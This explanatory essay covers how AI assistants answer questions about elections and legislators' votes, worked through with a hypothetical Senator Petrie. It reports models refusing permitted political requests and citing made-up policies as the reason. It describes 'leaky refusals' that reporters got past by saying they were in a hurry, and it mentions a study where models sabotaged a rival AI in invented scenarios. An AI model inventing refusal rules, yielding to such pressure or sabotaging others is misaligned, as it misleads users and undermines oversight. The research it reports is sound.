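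The most useful recent evidence of how assistants behave comes from a study by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) and a smaller test by NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's November 2 report on both.

The IFPG study put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline.

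The errors were very unevenly spread:

| Chatbot | Wrong or outdated answers about voting |
|---|---|
| Claude | About 1 in 3 |
| Copilot | About 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT | About 1 in 10 |

If all seven products answered equally many questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Claude's result is worse than the near-perfect scores in Anthropic's own test, but the two can't be compared directly because the IFPG study checked whether the answers were right, while Anthropic's test checked whether the model helped or declined when it should.

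Anthropic objected that the researchers reached Claude partly through an API, the connection that software developers use, where some of its safeguards may have been off. IFPG replied that it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. The full data aren't public, so outsiders can't settle the dispute yet.

Registration deadlines are among the easiest political facts to look up, because election officials publish them. Although a wrong deadline is not a wrong forecast, an assistant that gets one in three deadlines wrong may well misstate when the Senate votes on the Freight Inspection Act, or whether it has already voted.

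Two other findings are more relevant to Petrie. When the researchers asked about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made, the chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources. A question about Petrie's links to the railroads could have the same effect, and that is where a false claim would do the most harm. When the researchers asked who was winning a race, every product commonly cited sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Users can at least see where the odds came from, but assistants now readily give something close to an election forecast, whereas in 2024 many models refused to predict the winner of the presidential race.

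NPR reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters added that the voter was in a hurry, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative within two or three prompts. Grok first replied that it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for, then gave "a simple, quick list" in response to a follow-up question. IFPG's researchers use the term "leaky refusals" for refusals like these, which a few more prompts can easily overcome.

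OpenAI complained that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about frequency, and Anthropic found that only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week in September included requests for voting advice. But an ordinary user could easily mention being in a hurry. If a company banned forecasts about named politicians, users could probably get around the ban in the same way, and persistent users would get an answer that casual ones didn't.

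None of the five chatbots gave the independent voter a list. The liberal cared about abortion rights and the conservative about guns, but the independent cared about the cost of living, which every candidate promises to bring down. The chatbots may have found no obvious match, but the test included only one independent, which is too few to tell whether that was the reason.

### Different answers from different chatbots

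Users can also get different answers depending on which assistant they open. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* asked models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same voter questions every day. Over the 30 days to November 1, at least one of the four named a different candidate 42% of the time.

A typical question described an undecided Alaskan who wanted to limit oil drilling and asked which candidate for governor matched that priority. All four assistants chose the Democrat, and Gemini and Grok replied with only the letter of that answer. Gemini picked a candidate here after refusing NPR, perhaps because Google applies its limits in the app rather than in the model. The wording could also explain the difference, since a question about whose record fits an issue is easier to answer than one about whom to vote for.

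Voting Monitor compares the chatbots' picks with the polls:

| Senate race | Polls | Chatbots' picks |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Democrat +1.2 | Republican +12 |
| Iowa | Republican +1.0 | Republican +11 |
| Maine | Democrat +0.7 | Republican +12 |
| Michigan | Democrat +1.8 | Democrat +4.6 |
| Ohio | Democrat +4.6 | Democrat +23 |

The chatbots were matching candidates to issues, not forecasting winners, so the totals in the last column depend on which issues the questions mention. The Democratic wins in Alaska and Iowa don't show that the chatbots were wrong. If most of the questions about Maine came from voters with conservative priorities, an accurate chatbot would mostly name the Republican. The gaps therefore don't show a party tilt, and they don't all favor the same party.

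The polling figures also need care because they can conflict on the same page. For Alaska's governor race, the site's comparison shows the Republican Bernadette Wilson ahead by 2.4 points in the polls, but a summary written by one AI model and checked by another shows the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins about 20 points ahead of her.

### Uneven refusals

A chatbot that refuses to discuss some politicians and not others creates a different problem. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, looked for this problem in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). Researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world.

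The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, so no restrictive government had authority over the person asking. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing that country's laws against insulting the monarchy.

Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. It couldn't determine the cause, but possible causes include training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions.

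The Board didn't test forecasts. When the researchers asked for an opinion on whether people should support or protest against a government, the models refused about equally often for both kinds of country. Their refusal rates differed only when the researchers asked for protest material. "Will this senator vote for the bill?" is arguably more like a request for an opinion than a request for protest material, so refusals to forecast may differ less between countries than the 14% and 34% suggest.

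The answers to the opinion questions did differ, though, which a count of refusals alone would not have shown. The models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters.

The study also compared countries rather than rival parties in one country, so it can't show whether an assistant would give odds on a Democrat's vote but decline to for a Republican's. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku would estimate Trump's popularity but not Harris's. This shows that such differences can occur, but only in one small model that is now long out of date.

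The invented policies still matter for Petrie's case. If an assistant tells the volunteer that it has a policy against predicting how named politicians will vote, she has little reason to believe it, because OpenAI's usage policies contain no such rule and the same assistant may give her the odds on another senator's vote a minute later.

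## Should an assistant refuse, report the record or give a probability?

Suppose the volunteer asks only, "How will Senator Petrie vote on the Freight Inspection Act next week?" An assistant could follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I don't predict how individual politicians will vote. Senator Petrie's office may be able to tell you her position." |
| Report the record | "Petrie voted for a weaker inspection bill in November 2024. Last month she told a local paper that this bill would cost small railroads too much. I found no statement on how she will vote." |
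| Give a probability | "There is about a 70% chance that she votes yes." |

There is a reasonable case for refusing. No company appears to have published a test of how well its assistant predicts individual legislators' votes, so the 70% may be little more than a guess based on Petrie's party. A refusal also can't defame her or affect the vote. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the 2024 models in the study by Parikh and colleagues, often refused to predict Kamala Harris's popularity, writing, "I aim to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes."

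But a senator's vote is public business, and citizens are entitled to ask about it. The railroads' lobbyists can make their own forecasts, so a refusal mainly disadvantages people like the volunteer. She will still form an expectation, probably from Petrie's party, the same crude method that made the assistant's number suspect.

Refusals also vary by model and by user. In 2024, Cen and colleagues asked models which candidates fitted words such as "trustworthy" or "corrupt". GPT models refused most often and Gemini models least often. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Google's Gemma declined all 900 of the study's questions about abortion, while Claude answered conservative users far more often than other users. Those questions were about opinions, and refusals to forecast may follow a different pattern. Refusals of political requests in general are now fairly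 rare. In a test reported in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 3% and Grok 4.3 10%.

Reporting only the record is easier to defend, because the volunteer can check every sentence. But she then has to weigh Petrie's 2024 vote, which suggests a yes, against Petrie's complaint, which suggests a no. That is the hardest part, and someone who doesn't follow the Senate has little idea how to do it. The policy is also less neutral than it sounds, because the assistant's choice of facts can imply a forecast that nobody can score. Mentioning only the vote leaves the impression that Petrie will support the bill, while mentioning only the complaint suggests she won't.

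A probability answers the question and can be scored, but an overconfident one can be worse than saying 50%. People can also misread a good probability. In the survey experiment by Westwood and colleagues, roughly one in ten people confused a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's share of the vote. Someone who hears that a bill has a 70% chance of passing could similarly conclude that 70 senators support it.

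An assistant asked about an election should give the expected vote share as well as the chance of winning. For a bill, it can add the expected number of yes votes. Before the 2022 French presidential election, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues showed 2,934 people different versions of one forecast by The Economist (*The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, 2025). People who saw only the candidates' chances of reaching the second round raised their estimate of Emmanuel Macron's vote share by almost 5 percentage points, which made it less accurate. People who saw only projected vote shares lowered their estimate by about as much. Seeing both had no clear effect on that estimate, but it made people better at naming the two candidates who would advance.

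There is also a problem that no single user would notice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that many people now privately consult the same AI source, so their errors become correlated. If a million people guess at Petrie's vote separately, many of their mistakes cancel out, which doesn't happen if they all repeat one assistant's 70%.

On balance, the assistant should give the record and the probability together, so that the volunteer can see both how the assistant interprets the record and what its estimate is based on. It should give its own probability only if the company has tested its forecasts and found that they beat the simple party rule. Otherwise, it should give the record and the party's base rate, labelled as such. Refusal makes sense for parts of some questions, such as a guess about Petrie's health, but not for the whole subject of how politicians vote.

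### Building the answer

The assistant should first work out whether the user wants the record, a forecast or advice. The volunteer wants a forecast, so the assistant has to define what it is forecasting, which here is Petrie's vote on final passage if the Senate holds one by December 18.

Next the assistant looks up her votes and public statements, with dates. Petrie's complaint about costs may be out of date if the sponsors have since amended the bill. The assistant should also check that the votes aren't those of another legislator with the same surname.

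Then it needs a base rate. Suppose Petrie's party is split on this bill, so the usual figure for party loyalty doesn't help. Of its 25 senators who have announced a position, 10 support it, so a reasonable starting point is 40%. (It is only a starting point, because senators who announce early may differ from those who wait.)

The assistant can then adjust for what Petrie has done and said. This is easiest with odds, which compare the chance of a yes with the chance of a no. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. Suppose 70% of the bill's supporters in her party voted for the 2024 bill, and only 10% of its opponents did. A vote for the 2024 bill, like hers, is seven times as common among supporters as among opponents, so the odds rise to 14 to 3. If complaints about cost like hers are half as common among supporters as among opponents, the odds fall to 7 to 3.

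| Evidence | Change in the odds | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 25 senators in her party support the bill | Starting point | 40% |
| She voted for the 2024 bill | × 7 | 82% |
| She complained about the cost | × ½ | 70% |

In practice, the 7 and the ½ would be rough guesses. The method also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among supporters and among opponents. The answer would be 57% if her 2024 vote were four times as common among supporters as among opponents, and 77% if it were ten times as common. An honest answer is therefore "about 70%", with a range of perhaps 55% to 80%.

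Petrie's stated objection was the cost for small railroads, so an exemption for them would make a yes vote more likely. The assistant should say so if it has found no statement of how she will vote, and should add that it can't know what she has privately promised her party's leaders.

### What Metaculus's prompt leaves out

Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own forecasting bots, which is a good template for much of this reasoning. Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, then gives it the question, background, the exact criteria for a yes, a news summary and today's date. The model must then write out the steps described earlier, including one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. Metaculus also reminds the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly.

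Writing out both scenarios makes it harder for the model to settle on the first story it generates, and the exact criteria rule out vague forecasts. But the prompt alone doesn't make a bot forecast well. Metaculus ranked 65 bots that used essentially the same prompt with different models and settings, and even among the best 12, average scores ranged from 5.9 to 11.3.

The prompt was written for contests, and it lacks instructions that a question about a named person needs. It doesn't require the model to give sources or dates, or to separate what the person did from what the model infers. It doesn't have the model check the question for false assumptions, because Metaculus writes the questions itself. It also requires a number every time, even when the only evidence is the person's party.

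The scenarios are the riskiest part because a model asked to imagine how Petrie comes to vote no could invent a bribe or an illness. If the assistant then shows its reasoning, it tells the user a damaging story about a real person. For named politicians, the prompt should limit scenarios to public events, such as a failed amendment, pressure from party leaders or an announced absence.

For a member's vote, "status quo" should mean the member's last known position, or the party's position if the member has no known position. Most bills don't become law if nothing changes, but that doesn't help much in predicting how Petrie will vote once the Senate holds a roll call.

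### Three ordinary answers

In the first example, a user asks how Senator Doyle, a Republican, will vote on the Harbor Fees Act. Republican leaders support the bill and Democratic leaders oppose it.

> There is about a 97% chance that Senator Doyle votes yes if the Harbor Fees Act reaches a final vote this month. Republican leaders support the bill, and Doyle sided with his party on 194 of 200 contested votes last year. I found no statement from him about this bill. If he objected to it publicly, I would lower the figure.

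The answer gives a probability of 97% instead of saying "will" because Doyle broke with his party six times last year. It also states that the forecast is based on party loyalty, so nobody should quote it as Doyle's own view.

There is decent evidence that an assistant should put the number in the sentence itself, before any verbal phrase such as "likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports containing phrases such as "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. People's ranges overlapped with the official range by 66% on average when it appeared in brackets beside the phrase, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up helped much less. The order also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*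 describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely [20% chance]" tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range, while those who read "20% chance [unlikely]" gave answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

Assistants should avoid the word "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people tend to split between a meaning near zero and one near 50%. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that language models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, so an assistant that calls a yes vote "possible" may be more confident than the reader realises.

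The second answer is about Petrie, who is undecided.

> There is about a 70% chance that Senator Petrie votes yes if the Senate votes on final passage of the Freight Inspection Act by December 18. The evidence is mixed, and anything from 55% to 80% would be reasonable. She hasn't said how she will vote. She voted for a weaker inspection bill in November 2024, but on November 12 this year she told the Ashford Courier that the new bill would cost small railroads too much. Ten of the 25 senators in her party who have taken a position support it. An exemption for small railroads would make a yes more likely.

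This answer gives a range because the evidence conflicts. It reports the complaint as something Petrie told a newspaper, without treating it as her real motive. The assistant should write "She hasn't said" only after a proper search, because that is a strong claim. Otherwise it should write "I found no statement".

In the third example, Senator Lund belongs to the same party as Petrie and has said nothing about the bill.

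> I can only roughly estimate that Senator Lund has about a 40% chance of voting for the Freight Inspection Act. That is the share of supporters among the 25 senators in his party who have announced a position. I searched his website, press releases and floor speeches up to December 4 and found nothing about the bill or any earlier votes he cast on rail inspections. His office may be able to tell you more.

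Here the answer gives the warning before the number, because readers can learn almost nothing about Lund himself from the number. It includes the date of the search, since he could announce a position tomorrow. It doesn't call him undecided, because he may have already decided without announcing it.

### Switching the party label

Now suppose Doyle is a Democrat and everything else about the Harbor Fees Act stays the same.

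> There is about a 3% chance that Senator Doyle votes yes, if the Harbor Fees Act reaches a final vote this month. Democratic leaders oppose the bill, and Doyle sided with his party on 194 of 200 contested votes last year. I found no statement from him about this bill. If he endorsed it publicly, I would raise the figure.

The forecast has reversed, as it should, because the parties disagree about the bill. If the leaders' positions also switched, so that Democrats supported the bill and Republicans opposed it, the forecast should return to 97%.

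A smaller difference can also be legitimate. If Doyle had no voting record, the assistant might use his party's average loyalty in 2025, which was four points higher for Senate Republicans than for Senate Democrats. The assistant would then answer the same question with slightly different numbers for the two parties, for a reason anyone can check.

Nothing else should change. If the Republican Doyle gets three sentences of evidence, the Democratic Doyle shouldn't get a refusal, a lecture about uncertainty or a sentence about which unions fund him. The assistant also shouldn't describe one Doyle as "loyal" and the other as "partisan" for the same 194 votes.

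### When the question assumes something false

"Who is paying Petrie to block the rail bill?" contains two assumptions, that someone is paying her and that she is blocking the bill. Linguists call these presuppositions. They are harder to deal with than direct claims because giving a straightforward answer means accepting them.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested how models handle direct and loaded political questions. The researchers used the official positions of four German parties on 38 issues in the 2024 European election, taken from a government agency's voting guide. For each position they asked direct questions, such as whether a party supported border controls. They also wrote 882 loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro, which it didn't. Each model answered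 every question three times, and human annotators judged whether the replies to the loaded questions rejected the false claim, accepted it or left the matter unclear.

| Model | Rejected the false claim | Accepted it | Unclear | Direct questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 61.6% |

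Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false version all three times in only about 53% of cases. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models copy a human habit of avoiding open disagreement. GPT-4o's answers to the direct questions fit that explanation, since it got 89.5% right when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no.

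GPT-4o also rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more readily than those about other parties, even when it had little information about the AfD's position. Political bias could explain this, but the left-wing party Die Linke came a close second when the model had good information, so it may challenge claims about controversial parties more readily in general. Whatever the cause, false claims about centrist parties are more likely to go unchallenged.

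Those models are old, and newer ones do better but still have the problem. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge to test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. They did worst when a user demanded a piece of writing with evidence for the claim, failing 37% to 70% of the time. In a sample of 240 failures by two of the models, about 12% involved invented evidence, nearly always after a request for writing. A volunteer who asks for "a leaflet explaining who is paying Petrie" is making that kind of request.

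An assistant that checks every assumption in a question can do more harm than good. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false assumptions also reject more true ones. They classified 100 real questions to chatbots and found false assumptions in about 13. On one of their test sets, Gemini 3 Flash with web search identified 94% of false assumptions but wrongly rejected 24% of true ones. At those rates, and with one assumption per question, 100 users would get about 12 justified corrections and 21 unjustified ones. The real ratio could be better, because questions about politicians may contain more false assumptions and the test questions were artificial.

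The errors came mostly from models rejecting claims they couldn't confirm. An assistant should therefore distinguish between finding evidence against a claim and finding no evidence for it. The fourth answer, about who is paying Petrie, makes this distinction.

> Senator Petrie isn't currently blocking the Freight Inspection Act. The Senate plans to vote on it next week, and I think there's about a 70% chance she'll vote yes. I found no evidence that anyone is paying her to oppose it. Public filings show that railroad executives gave her campaign $12,000, about 0.3% of the $4.1 million it raised. Donations like these are legal, and they don't show why she votes as she does.

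The schedule shows that the first assumption is wrong, so the assistant says so plainly. On the second, it can report only that it found nothing. It mentions the donations because the user asked about money and the filings are public. It also gives the total, because $12,000 sounds like more on its own. If the user hadn't asked about money, putting the donations next to the forecast would have hinted at a bribe.

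### Harder requests

Some questions call for a guess about a politician's private life. Suppose Petrie missed three votes last week and a user asks whether she is seriously ill. If her office has announced that she is recovering from surgery, the assistant can say so, with the date, because it affects the forecast. If there is a 20% chance that she is absent, her chance of voting yes falls from 70% to 56%. If nobody has announced anything, the assistant can report the missed votes but should not guess about her health.

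Guesses about sexuality are worse, because they can do great harm and are usually wrong. Suppose 5% of senators are gay and have never said so, and some clue in their speeches picks out 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else. Only about 17% of the senators it picks out would be gay. A senator's earlier votes also predict their vote on a marriage bill far better than such a guess does.

Private motives might affect a vote. For example, a senator who hopes for a job with a railroad might vote no. But unless the senator has stated that hope, the assistant should report only the relevant public facts, such as a meeting, and not speculate about a motive that connects them.

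A first-term member with no record is a more common problem. Lund has at least voted on other bills, which an ideal-point model could use, but a senator who takes office in January 2027 may never have voted in Congress. The assistant can look for votes in a state legislature, campaign promises and answers to interest groups' questionnaires. If it finds none, it should give the party's figure and explain that it has no other evidence. It must also avoid attributing the previous senator's votes to the new one, an easy mistake when a web page is out of date.

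A lobbyist might ask the assistant to rank fifty members by how easily they could be swayed. The assistant can estimate each member's chance of voting yes, but that doesn't measure how persuadable the member is. A member at 50% may be open to argument, or may have decided firmly and told nobody. The assistant would have almost no evidence about which is true, and a ranking would hide that. Even a ranking by the chance of a yes vote would be unreliable for members near 50%. If the estimates are typically off by 10 points, a member estimated at 55% is actually more likely to vote yes than one estimated at 50% only about 64% of the time.

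A longer list is also more likely to contain a factual error. If the assistant gets something wrong about 3% of members, a list of fifty names has a 78% chance of containing at least one mistake. A better reply sorts the members into announced supporters, announced opponents and those who haven't declared, with a source for each and any changes they have publicly asked for. The lobbyist can use that to work out whose votes might be pivotal. The list shouldn't include personal weaknesses such as debts or a failing marriage.

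Some users want a bare yes or no. For Petrie, the assistant can say "Probably yes, about 70%", which is nearly as short and distinguishes a 70% chance from a 97% one. If the user insists on one word, "probably" is more honest than "yes". For a member at 50%, the assistant should say it's a toss-up, because "yes" or "no" would imply knowledge it doesn't have.

The last case is a business that builds a product on someone else's model and forbids political answers. A bank, for example, has good reasons to keep its customer-service assistant from discussing senators. The February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), since replaced, gives every instruction a level of authority. Businesses and users can't override OpenAI's top-level rules, but a business's instructions take priority over a user's, so the bank's assistant should decline the question about Petrie. It can do so honestly by saying, "I can't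 help with political questions here. The Senate's website publishes how each senator voted." It shouldn't claim that no information exists or that forecasting a senator's vote is illegal.

The bank's rule applies equally to both parties. But a business could tell its assistant to give odds on Democrats' votes and refuse for Republicans, or to tell everyone that Petrie will vote no. Users couldn't see such instructions and would mistake the answers for the assistant's honest estimate. The model's developer should prohibit these instructions in top-level rules that businesses can't change.

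## How can a model be trained to answer this way?

A good answer about Senator Petrie gives an accurate probability, cites sources, treats the parties equally and doesn't guess at motives. Developers have to train for accuracy in a different way from the other qualities, because the Senate's vote will provide some evidence about the 70%, but no event will show whether the answer was fair to her.

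### Training on resolved questions

A developer can teach a model to forecast by using questions that were resolved after its training data ended, so that the data doesn't contain the outcomes. The model gets a question, such as whether a government will survive a confidence vote, along with news from before a chosen date. It generates several answers, each with some reasoning and a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome, and the training software makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to better scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

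The reward is often the Brier score with a minus sign, so that smaller errors earn more. Honest forecasts get the best average score, which takes two lines to prove. If the model believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

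Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model this way. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, each with headlines from before a random date, and later added 100,000 questions written by software. On 1,265 newer questions, the model's Brier score was 0.215 before training and 0.190 after training with seven runs combined. The trained model's score was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1, but worse than the 0.151 of Polymarket's own prices.

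A later project, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), got a larger gain from fewer questions. Training on 5,120 questions generated from news articles improved a model's score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. The starting score was hardly better than always saying 50%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gained less in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), improving from 0.186 to 0.165 on 965 questions about politics, economics and other news. Giving each of those questions a 28.5% chance, the share that turned out yes, would have scored 0.204.

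That study also compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome gave the best calibration. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the Brier score made training more stable, possibly because the penalty for one bad forecast can't exceed 1. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the same OpenAI model on about 10,000 questions. The model gained seven points on Metaculus's 100-point scale when it had research summaries and forecasting tools, and three points without them.

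### Keeping the answers out

Leakage does more harm in training than in a test, because the model can learn to look for leaked answers instead of forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, and the wording of some gave away the answer. Training on the questions without fixing this made their model worse at forecasting. They also took articles from fixed monthly archives, because a search engine's date filter can let through an old page that someone has since updated.

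Questions that resolve early can leak their answers in a way that is harder to notice. If a question asking whether a minister will resign by 2028 has already resolved, she must have resigned, since a "no" would have to wait until 2028. For their Polymarket test, Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose original closing date had passed. They also dated every test forecast after the last training question had resolved, and trained on each question only once, in date order.

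*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a cleaner method, in which the model searched the web while answering questions that hadn't resolved yet, so no page could contain the outcome. The drawback is having to wait for the outcomes. The researchers shortened the wait by writing many questions that would resolve within three to seven days, but a question about a bill can take months.

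*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used the training set with the most reported political content. It had 2,113 Polymarket questions, 40% of them about politics. The model did its own searches during training, and filters removed pages from after the forecast date. Its calibration error fell by 31%, and on 265 new questions its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have beaten both, with a score of 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any that traders considered nearly settled, but the market still scored 0.189.

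Rewarding only the outcome also lets bad reasoning earn a good score. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, the trained model had to estimate, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. It found an article from August 2024 and, in its notes, listed what Trump would do "if elected 2024" as an uncertainty. It answered 20%, the question resolved no, and the forecast got an excellent score of 0.04.

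None of these studies reports a score for individual legislators' votes. Roll calls could supply many training questions, but a developer would have to choose them carefully. If defections are 5% of real votes and the developer raises them to half of the training set, hoping the model will get better at finding them, the model will learn to expect far too many. It would be safer to choose bills by something known before the vote, such as a public split among the party's leaders. This is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried.

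### Correcting the number afterwards

A developer can also adjust a model's forecasts without retraining it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% when the evidence supports 85%. To correct this they used Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities away from 50%:

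*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

They set *a* to √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier research on combining forecasts. For a 70% forecast, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 4.34 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. A 30% forecast becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same. The general version of Platt scaling also has a second number that shifts every forecast towards yes or no. Developers usually estimate both numbers from past forecasts.

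The correction helps only if the model's forecast was too close to 50%. If Petrie's true chance is 70%, changing the forecast to 81% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.22. The correction also worsens any forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%. A developer should therefore estimate *a* from the assistant's own past forecasts of votes. This too is a proposal, since Alur and colleagues tested the method on general questions.

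Averaging the forecasts from several runs is safer than relying on one. Suppose three runs give Petrie 60%, 70% and 80%, and she votes yes. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097, while the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If she votes no, the average forecast beats the runs' average score by the same amount. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so the average forecast can't score worse than the runs do on average. But averaging can't fix an error that all the runs share, such as missing an amendment.

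On one set of ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the AIA system's score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 (lower is better), and Platt scaling then improved it to 0.1076. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave 0.1191, worse than the plain average. Having a model search for facts to settle disagreements between the runs gave 0.1125 before scaling, better than the plain average.

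Newer models may need less correction. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear overall gain from correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts with Platt scaling. It is also not known whether correction works as well as training. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a fair comparison would need the same data, model and computing budget for both.

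In Murphy's method, the model updates a short record after each search, listing a probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The system combines five such runs. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, the method scored 73.3 on the benchmark's index, while a baseline that used market prices where they existed and base rates elsewhere scored 69.9. That gap is statistically significant. But on the market questions alone, which are closest to political forecasting, the lead was only 2.3 points and could easily be due to chance. The model was also given the market price. For both reasons, the result doesn't show that the method can beat traders on politics, although its record of evidence would be useful for a question like Petrie's.

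### Training for conduct

Developers start with written principles when they train a model's conduct. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training data.

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains how character training turns such principles into behaviour. Researchers write a list of traits, and Claude generates messages that might bring each trait out. It then writes several replies to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. Researchers use the rankings to train a separate preference model, which scores replies during further training. People don't rate the replies, but researchers check closely how each trait changes Claude's behaviour. These checks are necessary because a model with a biased idea of fairness would rank its replies according to that bias.

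By 2026, Anthropic was using character training to make Claude treat political viewpoints with equal depth, and was adding neutrality instructions to every conversation on Claude.ai.

Developers can also write preference examples directly, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to keep summaries neutral when the prompt is slanted. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses 3,240 generated pairs of political prompts to make a small Llama model more even-handed. Neither project was about forecasts.

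The table lists proposals for using these methods to teach a model how to answer the question about Petrie. A developer could put the principle in a constitution, use the message in character training, and use the two replies as a preference example.

| Aim | Principle | Message | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Give a source and date for every claim about a politician's record | "Has Petrie ever backed rail inspections?" | "She voted for the November 2024 bill", with a link to the roll call | "She has long supported rail safety" |
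| Equal treatment | Apply the same standard of evidence to every party | "How will Doyle vote on harbor fees?", asked once with each party label | The same kinds of evidence for both Doyles | Evidence for one Doyle and a refusal for the other |
| Restraint about motives | Report what politicians say and do, without guessing why | "Why is Petrie complaining about the bill?" | "She says it would cost small railroads too much" | "She is protecting her donors" |

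A model that ranks its own replies may place one with an invented link above one with no link, so a program should also open each link and confirm that the page supports the claim.

A developer who rewarded the model for giving identical answers when party labels were switched would teach it to ignore real evidence. Doyle's chance of voting yes, for example, rightly fell from 97% to 3% when only his party changed.

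Including reasons in the training examples probably helps. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes attempts to stop a model from misbehaving in invented scenarios, such as ones where it could sabotage a rival AI. Training on examples of good behaviour cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included reasoning about the model's values cut it to 3%. An example about Petrie could likewise include the reason for leaving out her motive, which is that nobody can check it. Anthropic's experiment wasn't about politics, so it's a guess that the result would carry over.

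### What can go wrong

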